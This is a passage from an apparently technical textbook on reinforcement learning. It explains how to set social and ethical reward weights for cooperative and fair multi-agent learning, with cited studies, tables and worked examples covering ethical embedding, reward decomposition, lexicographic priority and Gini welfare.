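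A game can also have more than one threshold. Suppose four agents each hold a dollar and can contribute any part of it to a common fund. The fund triples the first 50 cents of each contribution, doubles the rest, and pays out the total in equal shares. Under a formula from *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025), agents should contribute 50 cents if they keep less than 3/4 of their rewards, but the whole dollar only if they keep less than 1/2. Expressed as social weights, these thresholds are 1/9 and 1/3.

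### Finding the threshold by training

No such formula exists for a game in which agents move around a map. The 2025 work estimated the self-interest level of three such games by training independent PPO agents, with five random seeds per game. Two of the games had seven agents each: Commons Harvest, which resembles the Harvest game described earlier, and Clean Up, which resembles Cleanup.

Willis and colleagues began training with one agent and added the others gradually, so that each could learn how the game worked before it had to deal with many others. In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four shared the apples well, but groups of five to seven stripped the patches bare. The researchers introduced reward exchange only after this. They lowered $s$ in steps and continued training the same selfish agents, to find the value at which the agents would abandon a bad equilibrium they had already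 learned.

The table shows the group's average total reward near the threshold. The second column gives each share as the weight an agent places on each of the six others.

| Share kept ($s$) | Equivalent social weight | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 0.20 | 208 | |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 0.40 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 0.60 | 524 | 4,289 |
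| 0.18 | 0.75 | | 4,313 |

Willis and colleagues took the largest share whose result was not statistically worse than the best one. This put the self-interest level between 0.29 and 0.33 in Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Clean Up. An agent with a share of 0.29 still favours itself, because the rest is divided among six others and each of their apples counts for 0.4 of its own. The Clean Up estimate is less secure because the result at 0.29 had a p-value of 0.06, which counted as worse under the test's cut-off of 0.1. The more common cut-off of 0.05 would have moved the estimate up a step.

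A second round of training started from agents that had only played alone. In both games, results were best at the estimated self-interest level, better than with a full team reward, which gives every agent the same amount. Willis and colleagues suggest that keeping more of its own reward helps an agent see the effect of its actions and makes it less likely to become "lazy" and leave the work to others. With five seeds, this explanation is plausible but not established. Agents that kept slightly more than the threshold share also learned to cooperate, though more slowly, so the weight a group needs depends partly on what its members have already learned.

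The third game, Externality Mushrooms, had five agents. A red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to whoever eats it, and a green one gives 2 divided among all the agents. Eating a mushroom also makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green ones profits later when the others eat the new ones. Green is therefore the better choice even for a selfish agent, although eating it looks generous. PPO agents trained without the gradual build-up missed this because the benefit arrived much later. Sharing rewards did not help, and performance fell slightly as agents kept less of their own reward. When Willis and colleagues mixed trained policies in different proportions, the group did best with one defector among the five, which their definition of a social dilemma rules out. Poor group results can thus come from agents that haven't learned to pursue their own interests well, and a heavier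 social term does not fix that.

### Ethical embedding

Willis and colleagues looked for the weight that gives a group its highest total reward. A designer with a specific norm in mind might instead want the smallest weight that makes agents follow it. *Ethical embedding* is a method for computing that weight. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022) developed it for a single agent in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*. They separated writing an ethical reward from combining it with the task reward.

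Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2023), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments*, extended the method to several agents. Each agent's reward is $R_0 + w_e R_e$, where $R_0$ is the task reward and $R_e$ is the ethical reward. The ethical reward contains penalties for breaking a norm and bonuses for praiseworthy acts. The target is a *best-ethical* policy, which earns as much ethical reward as possible and, among all policies that do so, earns the most task reward. The exact method has four steps:

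1. Find each agent's best-ethical policy.
2. Fix the other agents' policies at their best-ethical ones, and find the agent's closest rival policy, the one with the next-highest ethical reward among those that are optimal at some weight.
3. Compute the weight at which the two policies have the same total value.
4. Take the largest of these weights over all agents and add a small margin.

In *Building Multi-Agent Environments with Theoretical Guarantees on the Learning of Ethical Policies*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez give an example in which two agents walk to their destinations and garbage may block either one's path. An agent earns 20 for the step that reaches its destination and loses 1 for each of its other steps. Its ethical reward is 10 for pushing the garbage into a bin and −10 for pushing it onto the other agent.

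For the left-hand agent, taking the garbage to the bin has a discounted task value of −0.59 and an ethical value of 2.4. The closest alternative is to push the garbage harmlessly aside, with values of 0.59 and 0. The two policies have equal total value when $-0.59 + 2.4\,w_e = 0.59$, so the ethical weight $w_e$ must be about 0.49. The right-hand agent is closer to its destination, so a detour reduces its task value more. Its values are 0.59 and 2.4 for using the bin, against 2.27 and 0 for pushing the garbage aside, so it needs a weight of 0.7. Both agents therefore get a weight of 0.71, just above the larger threshold. Independent Q-learners trained with this reward learned to use the bin and lost about 6% of their task reward.

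Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues proved that a sufficient weight exists if every agent has a best-ethical policy that is *dominant*, meaning that it is the best one whatever the others do. The proof relies on a finite game having finitely many deterministic policies. Each policy that earns less ethical reward than the best-ethical one also earns less in total once the weight passes some threshold, so the designer needs only a weight above the highest of these thresholds.

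The dominance condition excludes norms that are worth following only if others follow them too. The method also requires that some of the agents can fully achieve the ethical aim without help from the rest, as when one passer-by can rescue a drowning child. Finally, it needs a learning algorithm that reliably finds the best response to partners whose policies are fixed. Tabular Q-learning does this under the conditions given earlier, but a DQN is not guaranteed to.

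### An approximate version for neural networks

Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments*, gave up the guarantee in order to handle larger games. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Train the agents with a very large ethical weight. The resulting policies serve as the ethical reference.
2. Train them again with a weight of 0.
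3. For each agent, compute the weight at which its total return would be the same under both sets of policies. Take the largest of these weights and add a small margin $\delta$.
4. Train the agents at the new weight. If they do as well ethically as the reference, stop. Otherwise, repeat step 3 with the newly trained policies in place of the selfish ones, making sure that the weight rises each time.

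The test used a gathering game with five independent PPO agents. An agent needs 15 apples to survive and loses 1 point per step until it has them. Two of the agents always pick up an apple when they try, while the other three often fail. Agents can put apples into a donation box or take them out. Donating lowers the donor's task reward by 1 but adds 0.7 to its ethical reward once it has enough apples to survive. Taking apples without needing them lowers the ethical reward by 1.

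With a weight of 10, agent 5, one of the two efficient agents, had a task return of −164.65 and an ethical return of 15.33. With a weight of 0, the figures were −125.33 and −0.28. The two totals are equal when

$$w_e = \frac{-125.33 - (-164.65)}{15.33 - (-0.28)} = \frac{39.32}{15.61} \approx 2.52$$

The same calculation gives 2.11 for agent 3, the other efficient agent. The three inefficient agents had higher task returns in the ethical reference, so they needed no added incentive. The largest value is 2.52, which the margin raised to 2.6, and one round of training at that weight was enough.

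| Ethical weight | Task return, agent 3 | Task return, agent 5 | Runs in which all five survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −92.82 | −125.33 | 0% |
| 2.6 | −124.56 | −138.02 | 100% |
| 10 | −137.98 | −164.65 | 100% |

At a weight of 2.6, one efficient agent lost about 32 points and the other about 13, while each inefficient agent gained between 176 and 237. Raising the weight to 10 saved no more lives and lowered the efficient agents' returns considerably further. Some of that further drop may be chance variation between training runs, since there is only one set of returns per weight.

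The calculation in step 3 has a weakness that doesn't show up in this game. It compares an agent's return when everyone is ethical with its return when everyone is selfish, but in a social dilemma the temptation is to be selfish while the others are ethical. Suppose an ethical reward of 1 for cooperating is added to the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation brings a task reward of 3 and mutual defection brings 1, so the formula suggests that no ethical weight is needed. But an agent that defects alone still gets 1 more than it would by cooperating, and cooperation becomes the best choice only when the weight exceeds 1. The algorithm would have to raise the weight past 1 in steps of $\delta$, with a complete training run at each step.

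### Is the smallest sufficient weight the best one?

Mayoral-Macau and colleagues prefer the smallest sufficient weight, partly because extra rewards can cost money and partly because a designer should interfere with a system as little as possible. They also warn that a large weight can destabilise a neural network's training and lead agents to ignore their own goals. The efficient gatherers' losses at a weight of 10 fit the concern about agents ignoring their own goals.

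For a DQN, however, a weight just above the threshold leaves very little room for error. Take the Prisoner's Dilemma with a weight of 0.34, a discount factor of 0.99 and a partner that always cooperates. Cooperating earns $3 + 3 \times 0.34 = 4.02$ per round, so its correct Q-value is 402. Defecting once and then cooperating is worth 401.98. The network must distinguish two values of about 400 that differ by only 0.02. With a weight of 1, the values are 600 and 598, and the difference is a hundred times as large. Exact methods can use a weight just above the threshold because their values contain no error. A designer who uses a DQN should set the weight above the threshold by a margin that is large compared with the network's estimation error.

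### Weights measured from people

Another option is to take the weight from human behaviour. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, used data from 40 people who chose between a safe payoff and a lottery, sometimes for themselves alone and sometimes for a partner as well. Participants regularly rated their happiness from 0 to 100. Mehta and Shah estimated how much more a partner's bad outcome lowered a participant's happiness when the participant had made the choice than when the partner had. The estimate was 1.118.

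They then trained two PPO agents on a similar task. When an agent chose the lottery for both and its partner received less than the lottery's average payoff, the chooser lost $w$ times the shortfall. People choosing for a partner had taken the safe option 48.4% of the time. The agents took it 10.1% of the time with no penalty, 15.0% with $w = 0.5$, 39.8% with $w = 1$ and 45.9% with the measured weight.

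That is a close match, but it is weak evidence for the method. The standard error of the estimate was 7.39, so the data are compatible with anything from a large negative weight to a large positive one. The estimate is also in happiness points per bad outcome, while the agents' penalty multiplies a shortfall in payoff, and the study doesn't show that the two should convert one to one. Mehta and Shah tried no weight above 1.118 and trained with a single random seed, so a weight of 1.3 might have matched people better still. Their approach does give designers a clear target, the rate at which people make the safe choice, and they could tune the weight to it directly.

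### A weight that changes with behaviour

*HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed weight with a *reputation* between 0 and 1, which falls at once when an agent breaks a social norm and recovers gradually while the agent behaves well. Positive task rewards are multiplied by the reputation, and penalties grow as it falls, so an agent with a reputation of 0 gets no reward for doing its task well and double the usual penalties. The agent's state includes its reputation because the reward depends on it. The program enforces safety rules separately, by replacing any action that would break one.

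Because the reputation multiplies the task reward, a designer doesn't have to decide how many task points a norm violation is worth, but still has to choose how quickly the reputation recovers. In a small grid world where the shortest routes crossed a lawn, the route around the lawn had a return of 67 at every recovery speed. The most direct route across it returned 86 when recovery took four steps, but only 15 when it took five. A less intrusive shortcut still had the highest return until recovery took about nine steps. Slowing recovery does not reduce the return of an agent that follows the norm, so a designer can keep slowing it until following the norm gives the highest return.

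Varys and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated road junction, where the only learner was a single car trained with a version of deep Q-learning that included Double DQN. They tried three recovery speeds. The car still drove too fast when recovery took 4 or 15 steps, but it behaved like the simulated human drivers when recovery took 45, about a fifth of the journey. The researchers still needed trial and error, but the quantity they were setting had a more intuitive meaning.

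### A weight means nothing without a scale

Multiplying every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma by 10 does not change the dilemma. If the social term is a share of the other agent's payoff, it also grows tenfold, and the threshold remains 1/3. A fixed bonus stays the same size, so a bonus of 5 for cooperating outweighs the gain of 1 from defecting under the original payoffs, but not the gain of 10 after the change.

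*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with policy-gradient agents and 20 runs per method. One method, MATE, has agents send each other tokens of a fixed value. With unchanged rewards, it was among the most cooperative methods in the larger games. When the rewards grew, shrank or fluctuated during training, cooperation under MATE declined in all but one case, sometimes below the level of agents with no incentives.

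In Altmann and colleagues' own method, DRIVE, agents exchange the difference between their rewards, which changes along with the payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this effectively swaps the outcomes of exploitation, so a lone defector gets 0 and its victim gets 4. Cooperation is then the better choice whatever the scale of the payoffs, and the designer has no weight to set. However, the agents must report their rewards honestly, and Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that false reports could penalise agents that had done nothing wrong.

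The weight is harder to choose when the agents' rewards are on different scales. Suppose one agent's payoffs are ten times as large as the other's. The agent with small payoffs gives up 1 to provide 30, so it cooperates at any weight above 1/30. The agent with large payoffs gives up 10 to provide 3, so it needs a weight above 3.3. At a weight of 1 it defects, which produces a higher total reward than cooperating would. Whether this is a good outcome depends on whether a point is worth the same to both agents, which can't be determined from the rewards alone.

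Terms that penalise inequality have the same problem. In *Fairness over Equality* (2026), inequity aversion produced only partial cooperation when some agents earned larger rewards than others. Under another social reward, agents with low rewards attacked those with high rewards because that narrowed the gap. Correcting the social rewards for such differences removed the problem. In a related test, independent Q-learners reached full cooperation much faster with the corrected form of inequity aversion than with the original.

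### Clipping and normalisation

Engineers often rescale rewards before a DQN learns from them, and some ways of doing this change the social weight. For example, the original Atari DQN clipped each reward to its sign. The table shows the effect of this clipping on the Prisoner's Dilemma with a social weight of 1.

| Reward used for training | Both cooperate | Defect against a cooperator | Cooperate with a defector | Both defect |
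|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, no clipping | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Add, then clip the total | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clip each payoff, then add | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Clipping the total leaves the network nothing to learn. Clipping each payoff first produces a game in which an agent does best by matching its partner's move, and mutual defection is as good as mutual cooperation. This holds for any positive weight, because clipping removes the difference between a gain of 1 and a gain of 3 that produced the threshold of 1/3.

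Dividing the total reward by a constant is safer, because it preserves the trade-off. Dividing each component by its own standard deviation, a common way to put signals on a similar scale, changes the trade-off. If the task reward has a standard deviation of 2 and the social term one of 0.5, a nominal weight of 1 becomes an effective weight of 4. If the program keeps updating the standard deviations, the effective weight also shifts during training. For example, as agents learn to share more evenly, the standard deviation of a fairness term shrinks and its effective weight rises. A designer can avoid this by fixing the scales before training. Recording the two components separately also lets the designer change the weight later.

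### Compromises that no weight can reach

Even with well-chosen scales, a weighted sum can't produce every reasonable compromise. Suppose an agent has three possible policies:

| Policy | Task return | Fairness return | Total with weight $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 10 | 0 | $10$ |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 | $4 + 4w$ |
| Self-sacrificing | 0 | 10 | $10w$ |

The balanced policy beats the selfish one only if $w$ is above 1.5, and it beats the self-sacrificing one only if $w$ is below two thirds. No weight satisfies both conditions, so tuning $w$ will never make the agent learn the balanced policy. The agent switches from the selfish policy to the self-sacrificing one as $w$ passes 1. If the balanced policy returned 6 on each measure, it would score highest at every weight between two thirds and 1.5.

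The difference is that tossing a coin between the two extreme policies gives 5 on each measure on average, which is better than 4 but worse than 6. A weighted sum can select only policies that no such mixture beats, which lie on the *convex hull* of the possible returns. But if each episode matters in itself, a coin toss is a poor substitute for a balanced policy, because half of the episodes would have no fairness and the other half would leave the task undone.

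Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues explain that ethical embedding avoids this problem because its target earns the maximum ethical reward and so always lies on the convex hull. For the same reason, a designer who wants a compromise between the task and the norm can't use it.

A designer could instead score each policy by the smaller of its two returns, which gives the balanced policy 4 and the others 0. Q-learning can't use this score by applying it at each step. If an agent earns one task point in the first step and one fairness point in the second, the smaller reward is 0 at each step, but the smaller total is 1. The agent would need to observe its running totals, as in the fairness problems with memory described earlier.

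## Should one network learn both aims, or should each have its own?

A designer can train one network to learn the value of a weighted sum of the task reward and the social term, or train a separate network for each and have the program add their outputs whenever it chooses an action. The two designs behave identically if the estimates are exact and the weight stays fixed. They differ when the designer wants to change the weight, when someone asks why the agent acted as it did, or when the estimates contain errors.

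### Three designs

Let $r_T$ be the task reward, $r_S$ the social term, $w$ the social weight and $a^*$ the next action, with a hat marking the target network. Under Double DQN, a single network learns from

$$y = r_T + w\,r_S + \gamma\,\hat Q(s',a^*), \qquad a^* = \arg\max_{a} Q(s',a)$$

Separate networks, $Q_T$ for the task and $Q_S$ for the social term, each learn from their own reward:

$$y_T = r_T + \gamma\,\hat Q_T(s',a^*), \qquad y_S = r_S + \gamma\,\hat Q_S(s',a^*)$$

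$$a^* = \arg\max_{a}\,\big[Q_T(s',a) + w\,Q_S(s',a)\big]$$

Both targets use the same $a^*$, the action with the highest combined value, so $y_T + w\,y_S$ equals the single-network target. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) relies on this equivalence to train a robot with one network per reward component.

The third design starts from an existing task network, perhaps one the designer trusts or has no right to alter. The designer freezes $Q_T$, trains only $Q_S$, and adds the two when the agent acts.

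Separate values also make a decision easier to explain. Suppose giving food away has a task value of 3 and a social value of 6, while keeping it has values of 5 and 1. With a social weight of 1, the agent gives the food away, and the separate values show that it did so because of the social term. A single network would output only the totals, 9 and 6. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues built explanations of this kind in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, comparing actions by their trade-offs between types of reward.

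### Why both networks must use the same next action

Training each network as an ordinary DQN, with the maximum of its own outputs in its target, would be simpler, but the networks would then overestimate the value of situations in which the two aims conflict.

Suppose an agent has two actions. "Split" shares some food with a neighbour, for a task reward of 6 and a social reward of 6, and ends the episode. "Pick" earns no reward but gives the agent an apple, which it can eat in the next step for a task reward of 10 or give away for a social reward of 8. The weight is 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9.

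| | Task value | Social value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Pick, each network using its own best next action | 9 | 7.2 | 16.2 |
| Pick, both networks using the combined best action (eat) | 9 | 0 | 9 |

In the middle row, the task network's value includes the reward for eating the apple, and the social network's value includes the reward for giving the same apple away. The agent therefore picks the apple, although splitting the food is worth more. The sum of two maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the sum, so this error always inflates the total.

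*Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) introduced the design in which several learners report Q-values and an arbitrator picks the action with the highest sum. It showed that the resulting policy is globally optimal if each learner uses Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning whose target uses the action the agent actually takes next, but suboptimal if each uses ordinary Q-learning.

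The error can stop an agent from acting. If the agent in the example can also hold the apple for another step, holding appears to be worth 16.2 and eating only 10, so the agent holds the apple forever and earns nothing. This happens at any discount factor above about 0.56. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, call such a state an *attractor* and note that adding randomness to the policy does not help. In their test, a character in a maze collected fruit and avoided ghosts. Learners that used their own best actions got stuck at high discount factors. At low ones they scored well without noise, but their scores collapsed with it. Learners that used the combined agent's next action scored well and coped with noise.

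Empathic DQN has a version of the same flaw. It estimates the agent's own future reward by assuming the agent will take the best selfish action in the next state, even though a different network, $Q_{emp}$, selects the agent's actions.

### DECAF

Kumar and Yeoh compared all three designs in DECAF, their Double DQN system for allocating resources. Each agent scores the actions open to it. A central controller then assigns every agent one action by solving an integer linear program, an optimisation problem made up of yes-or-no choices. The solution maximises the sum of the scores without using more resources than are available. During training, DECAF solves the same kind of problem for the next state, and every target uses the resulting allocation. This extends the rule about a shared $a^*$ from one agent's action to the whole group's.

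They used five environments:

- **Matthew:** ten agents collect resources, with three available at a time. Each resource makes its collector larger and faster, and four agents start out larger, so early leads tend to grow.
- **Job:** four agents move on a grid with one job at its centre, and only the agent on that square earns a reward.
- **JobAlloc:** the same problem without the grid. An agent can take the job only if it was free when the step began, so each handover costs a step in which nobody works.
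- **Plant:** five agents gather three types of resource to build units, and some agents' units need fewer resources than others'.
- **BiasedDM:** the controller gives one resource per step to one of five agents. It gains 0.2 for choosing agent 1, rising to 1 for agent 5, while fairness depends on each agent's share of the resources.

Kumar and Yeoh trained five models for each setting. Their baselines were FEN, in which a higher-level network decides when each agent acts greedily and when it acts fairly, and SOTO, a policy-gradient method that maximises a welfare function. Neither was built for central allocation, so Kumar and Yeoh adapted each in two ways. The first fed the policies' action probabilities to the controller as if they were Q-values. The second, which worked better, let agents choose in random order and blocked any action whose resources had run out. The baselines also received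 five times as many training steps.

DECAF weights utility by $1-\beta$ and fairness by $\beta$, which is equivalent to a social weight of $\beta/(1-\beta)$. For each design, the table shows the $\beta$ that gave the highest value of $0.1 \times \text{utility} - 0.9 \times \text{variance}$. Lower variance means a more equal outcome.

| Method | Matthew: $\beta$ | Utility | Variance | JobAlloc: $\beta$ | Utility | Variance |
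|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.2 | 140.0 | 26.95 | 0.2 | 96.28 | 4.44 |
| Separate networks | 0.5 | 108.1 | 1.28 | 0.2 | 95.81 | 2.54 |
| Frozen task network | 0.5 | 85.5 | 5.17 | 0.2 | 96.00 | 1.48 |
| FEN | | 47.39 | 45.90 | | 99.89 | 1,839.76 |
| SOTO (α-fairness) | | 42.77 | 3.33 | | 94.42 | 923.46 |
| SOTO (Gini) | | 43.02 | 3.32 | | 90.92 | 421.93 |

FEN's result in JobAlloc is close to that of one agent keeping the job for all 100 steps, which would give a variance of 1,875. All three DECAF designs found a fair rotation. Sharing the job among four agents takes at least three handovers, so a total utility of about 96 is near the most that such a rotation can achieve.

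In Matthew, the separate networks beat both baselines on utility and equality, but the single network did not. By the formula used to select the weights, the single network scores −10.3, the separate networks 9.7 and SOTO 1.3. In most comparisons, though, the single and separate networks performed similarly, as expected given that their targets are equivalent.

The comparison with the baselines is less even than the table suggests. Unlike DECAF, FEN and SOTO did not train on variance, discount past utility as described earlier, or give each agent a small random amount of starting wealth. Without that starting wealth, the group begins perfectly equal, so any gain looks unfair and agents can learn to avoid useful actions. When Kumar and Yeoh replaced variance with α-fairness, here the sum of the logarithms of the agents' totals, SOTO was competitive in Job and JobAlloc and some DECAF models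 did worse.

The selected $\beta$ was 0.2 in Job and JobAlloc, 0.2 or 0.5 in Matthew, and 0.8 in Plant. In BiasedDM it was 0.999 for the separate networks, 0.9995 for the frozen task network and 1 for the single network, which therefore gave utility no weight. The relative scales of utility and the social reward explain most of these differences. Compared with an equal split, giving agent 5 everything in BiasedDM adds 40 to utility but raises the variance of the shares only from 0 to 0.16. The social weight must exceed 250 to outweigh that gain, which corresponds to a $\beta$ above 0.996.

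### Changing the weight after training

A single network has the weight built into its values, so a new weight normally requires new training. With separate networks, the designer can change $w$ in the sum that chooses actions without retraining. In Matthew, Kumar and Yeoh tested separate networks trained at each value of $\beta$ on all the other values. Raising $\beta$ reduced the variance, and lowering it increased utility. Three trained models, each used for nearby weights, nearly matched the full range of trade-offs obtained by training a model for every weight.

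They also proved that raising the weight never makes the chosen allocation less fair in the current step, and that a large enough weight ensures that the fairest available allocation is chosen. But the proofs assume perfect estimates and a discount factor of 0, which means the agents ignore everything after the current step. The evidence for long-term fairness therefore comes only from the experiments.

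With look-ahead, changing the weight leaves the networks slightly out of date. In the apple example, networks trained with a weight of 1 give "pick" a social value of 0, because the agent would eat the apple. At a weight of 2 the agent would give the apple away, so picking is worth $2 \times 7.2 = 14.4$, but the old networks still give it a value of 9. The error matters little for small changes in the weight but could matter a good deal for large ones.

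A frozen task network has a more persistent version of this problem. At a weight of 2, a newly trained social network correctly gives "pick" a social value of 7.2, but the frozen network still gives it a task value of 9, which is right only if the agent goes on to eat the apple. Picking therefore totals 23.4, and the agent again prefers it to splitting, which is worth 18. Kumar and Yeoh attribute the design's weakness to a different problem, that a large fairness weight leads agents into situations that were rare in the task network's training. Both problems grow with the weight. In Job, the frozen design reached a utility of 62, against about 88 for the other two designs. Its advantage is that behaviour returns to that of the trusted task model as the weight approaches 0.

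A single network can also handle many weightings of the two aims if it takes the weight as an input and is trained on randomly chosen values. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, a review of the field from an ethical perspective by Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon, describes this as the usual approach when a designer wants policies for many weighted sums.

### Putting the ethical aim first

Some designers don't want any gain on the task to make up for an ethical loss. *Lexicographic* Q-learning gives one aim strict priority, much as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter and uses the second only to break ties. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) keep a separate Q-function for each aim. The agent first discards every action whose ethical value is more than a small tolerance $\tau$ below the best, then takes the remaining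 action with the highest task value.

| Action | Ethical value | Task value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10.00 | 1 |
| B | 9.95 | 6 |
| C | 7.00 | 20 |

With a tolerance of 0.1, the agent chooses B. With a tolerance of 0.01 it chooses A, and no task value, however large, would make it choose C. The target for the task network follows the same rule:

$$y_T = r_T + \gamma \max_{a \in \Delta(s')} Q_T(s',a)$$

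Here $\Delta(s')$ is the set of actions that pass the ethical filter in the next state. Without this restriction, the task network would count rewards from actions the agent will never take.

Skalse and colleagues proved that the tabular version converges to the right policy under conditions much like those for ordinary Q-learning, provided the tolerance is above 0 but smaller than the smallest difference between any two actions' correct Q-values. The designer usually can't know that difference in advance. For other tolerances $\tau$, they bound the eventual loss on the top-priority aim by $\tau/(1-\gamma)$. With a tolerance of 0.1 and $\gamma$ at 0.99, the bound is 10. The designer has to choose a tolerance instead of a weight, and in a DQN it must be large enough to allow for estimation error.

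They also tested a deep version, with a neural network and a replay buffer, in three single-agent environments with ten runs each. In one, the agent had to balance a pole on a cart while keeping the cart in a safe region, and the deep version earned the most reward of the safer methods. In another, a grid with unsafe squares where each step had a 10% chance of moving the agent at random, it was the safest method but earned no reward. Strict priority may partly explain this, since a route near an unsafe square always carries some risk. But policy-gradient versions of the same rule earned the most reward in that grid, so priority alone doesn't explain the failure.

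At a busy road junction, every method collided about as often as a random driver, but task rewards still rose. Skalse and colleagues regard this as failing gracefully, because the agent still learns its lower-priority aim. This is worrying when the higher-priority aim is ethical, because a car that can't learn to avoid collisions still learns to reach its destination.

A *thresholded* method relaxes strict priority by letting the agent pursue the task once the ethical return reaches a set level. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) describes earlier methods in this area as heuristics without guarantees. The Bellman equation, which defines a state's value through the values of the states that follow it, does not apply to these methods, and some never reach the goal. The proof by Skalse and colleagues covers strict priority without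 a threshold.

An agent can also set priorities by reasoning about its obligations instead of comparing Q-values. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) simulated a delivery agent that crosses a bridge from which people sometimes fall into the water. A reasoning unit derives the agent's current obligations from facts such as "a person is in the water". It then hands control to a component for the relevant obligation, such as a deep learner trained to rescue people. The agent uses a moral judge's feedback on individual cases to learn which facts create obligations. The program never adds moral values to task values, so the designer doesn't have to choose a weight between them, but somebody has to supply the moral judgements.

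### Welfare functions that favour the worst-off

A designer who wants a compromise, and not strict priority, can score the returns with a non-linear function. The *generalised Gini* function sorts the users' returns from lowest to highest and gives the largest weight to the lowest:

$$G(v) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \omega_i\, v_i^{\uparrow}, \qquad \omega_1 > \omega_2 > \dots > \omega_n > 0$$

Suppose three policies give two users returns of (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10), as in the earlier example where no weighted sum could select the compromise. With a weight of 0.8 on the lower return and 0.2 on the higher, the policies score 2, 4 and 2, so the balanced policy scores highest. The function ignores which user is which, and moving some return from a better-off user to a worse-off one raises the score as long as the transfer is smaller than the gap between them.

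Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, built this function into a DQN. Their network outputs a vector for each action, with one Q-value per user. It learns from

$$\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{r} + \gamma\,\hat{\mathbf{Q}}(s',a^*), \qquad a^* = \arg\max_{a}\, G\big(\mathbf{r} + \gamma\,\hat{\mathbf{Q}}(s',a)\big)$$

The network can't simply predict the Gini score, because the score of a total is not the sum of the scores of its parts. For the same reason, a plan that is best from the starting state may no longer look best from a later state.

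They tested the method with a single controller serving several users, with 50 runs per method. One task was to keep sea otters and the abalones they eat at balanced population densities. The Gini DQN produced more equal densities than ordinary DQN, but a lower total. At a simulated road junction with four approaches, the Gini DQN also had a better Gini score than ordinary DQN, but a PPO version did best. A possible reason is that the fairest policy may need to choose at random, whereas a DQN chooses greedily.

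What users have already received also matters. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) gives an example in which two users have received 10 and 0 so far, and the weights are again 0.8 and 0.2. One action would add (0, 10) and the other (5, 5). On future rewards alone, the actions score 2 and 5, so the agent would split the reward evenly. On final totals, which would be (10, 10) and (15, 5), they score 10 and 7, so the agent should give everything to the user who has nothing. The paper's deep Q-learning method therefore adds past rewards to the state, as with the history-dependent rewards discussed earlier. Over five seeds in each of three environments, the paper's Gini methods had higher welfare scores than methods without a fairness function.

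### Fair on average or fair every time?

With a non-linear score, the designer must decide whether to average the returns across episodes and then score the result, or score each episode and then average the scores. The choice can change which policy ranks higher. The earlier coin toss between the policies that return (10, 0) and (0, 10) has an average return of (5, 5), which gets a Gini score of 5 and beats the balanced policy's 4. If each episode is scored separately, the coin toss gets only 2 every time and ranks below the balanced policy.

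*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that fairness requires applying the score to the average return, and criticises earlier work for maximising the average of the scores instead. Fan, Tian and Peng (2022) had maximised average Nash welfare, the geometric mean of the users' returns, in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. They proved that finding even an approximately optimal policy is computationally intractable in the tabular case, though their non-linear Q-learning did better in experiments than weighted sums.

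The right choice depends on whether people can accept unequal treatment in one episode if it evens out over many. Deschamps and colleagues give the example of a delivery firm with two large clients. A policy that serves only one client in each episode treats both equally on average, but a client who is not served in an episode may cancel the contract. A designer with such clients should score fairness within each episode.

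Deep Q-learning struggles to ensure that each outcome is fair, because a Q-value averages over possible outcomes. Suppose one action leads to (10, 0) or (0, 10) with equal probability, and another always leads to (4, 4). The Q-vector for the first action is (5, 5), so the agent chooses it, although it leaves one user with nothing every time. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024), in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, call this problem *value function interference*.

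Their own example uses three rewards and a utility equal to twice the first minus the product of the other two. The first action randomly returns (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1), each with a utility of 9, but the average of the two, (7, −3, −3), has a utility of 5. The second action always returns (8, −3, −3), with a utility of 7. An agent that compares the utilities of average rewards therefore prefers the second action, even though the first always gives a utility of 9. They ran tabular Q-learning 100 times at each of many settings. With learning rates of 0.7 or below, all but one run ended with the wrong action.

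Interference can occur even when nothing in the environment is random. If two later actions have the same utility but different reward vectors, an agent that breaks ties at random will average those vectors when it values the earlier step. Always breaking ties the same way reduced the share of runs that ended with a wrong policy by almost 30 percentage points. It did not remove the problem, because the agent's preferred action can also change during learning. Vamplew and colleagues expect DQNs to be especially susceptible because a DQN's preferred actions change very often, but they did not test one. In a group of learners, changes in partners' behaviour would also cause averaging.

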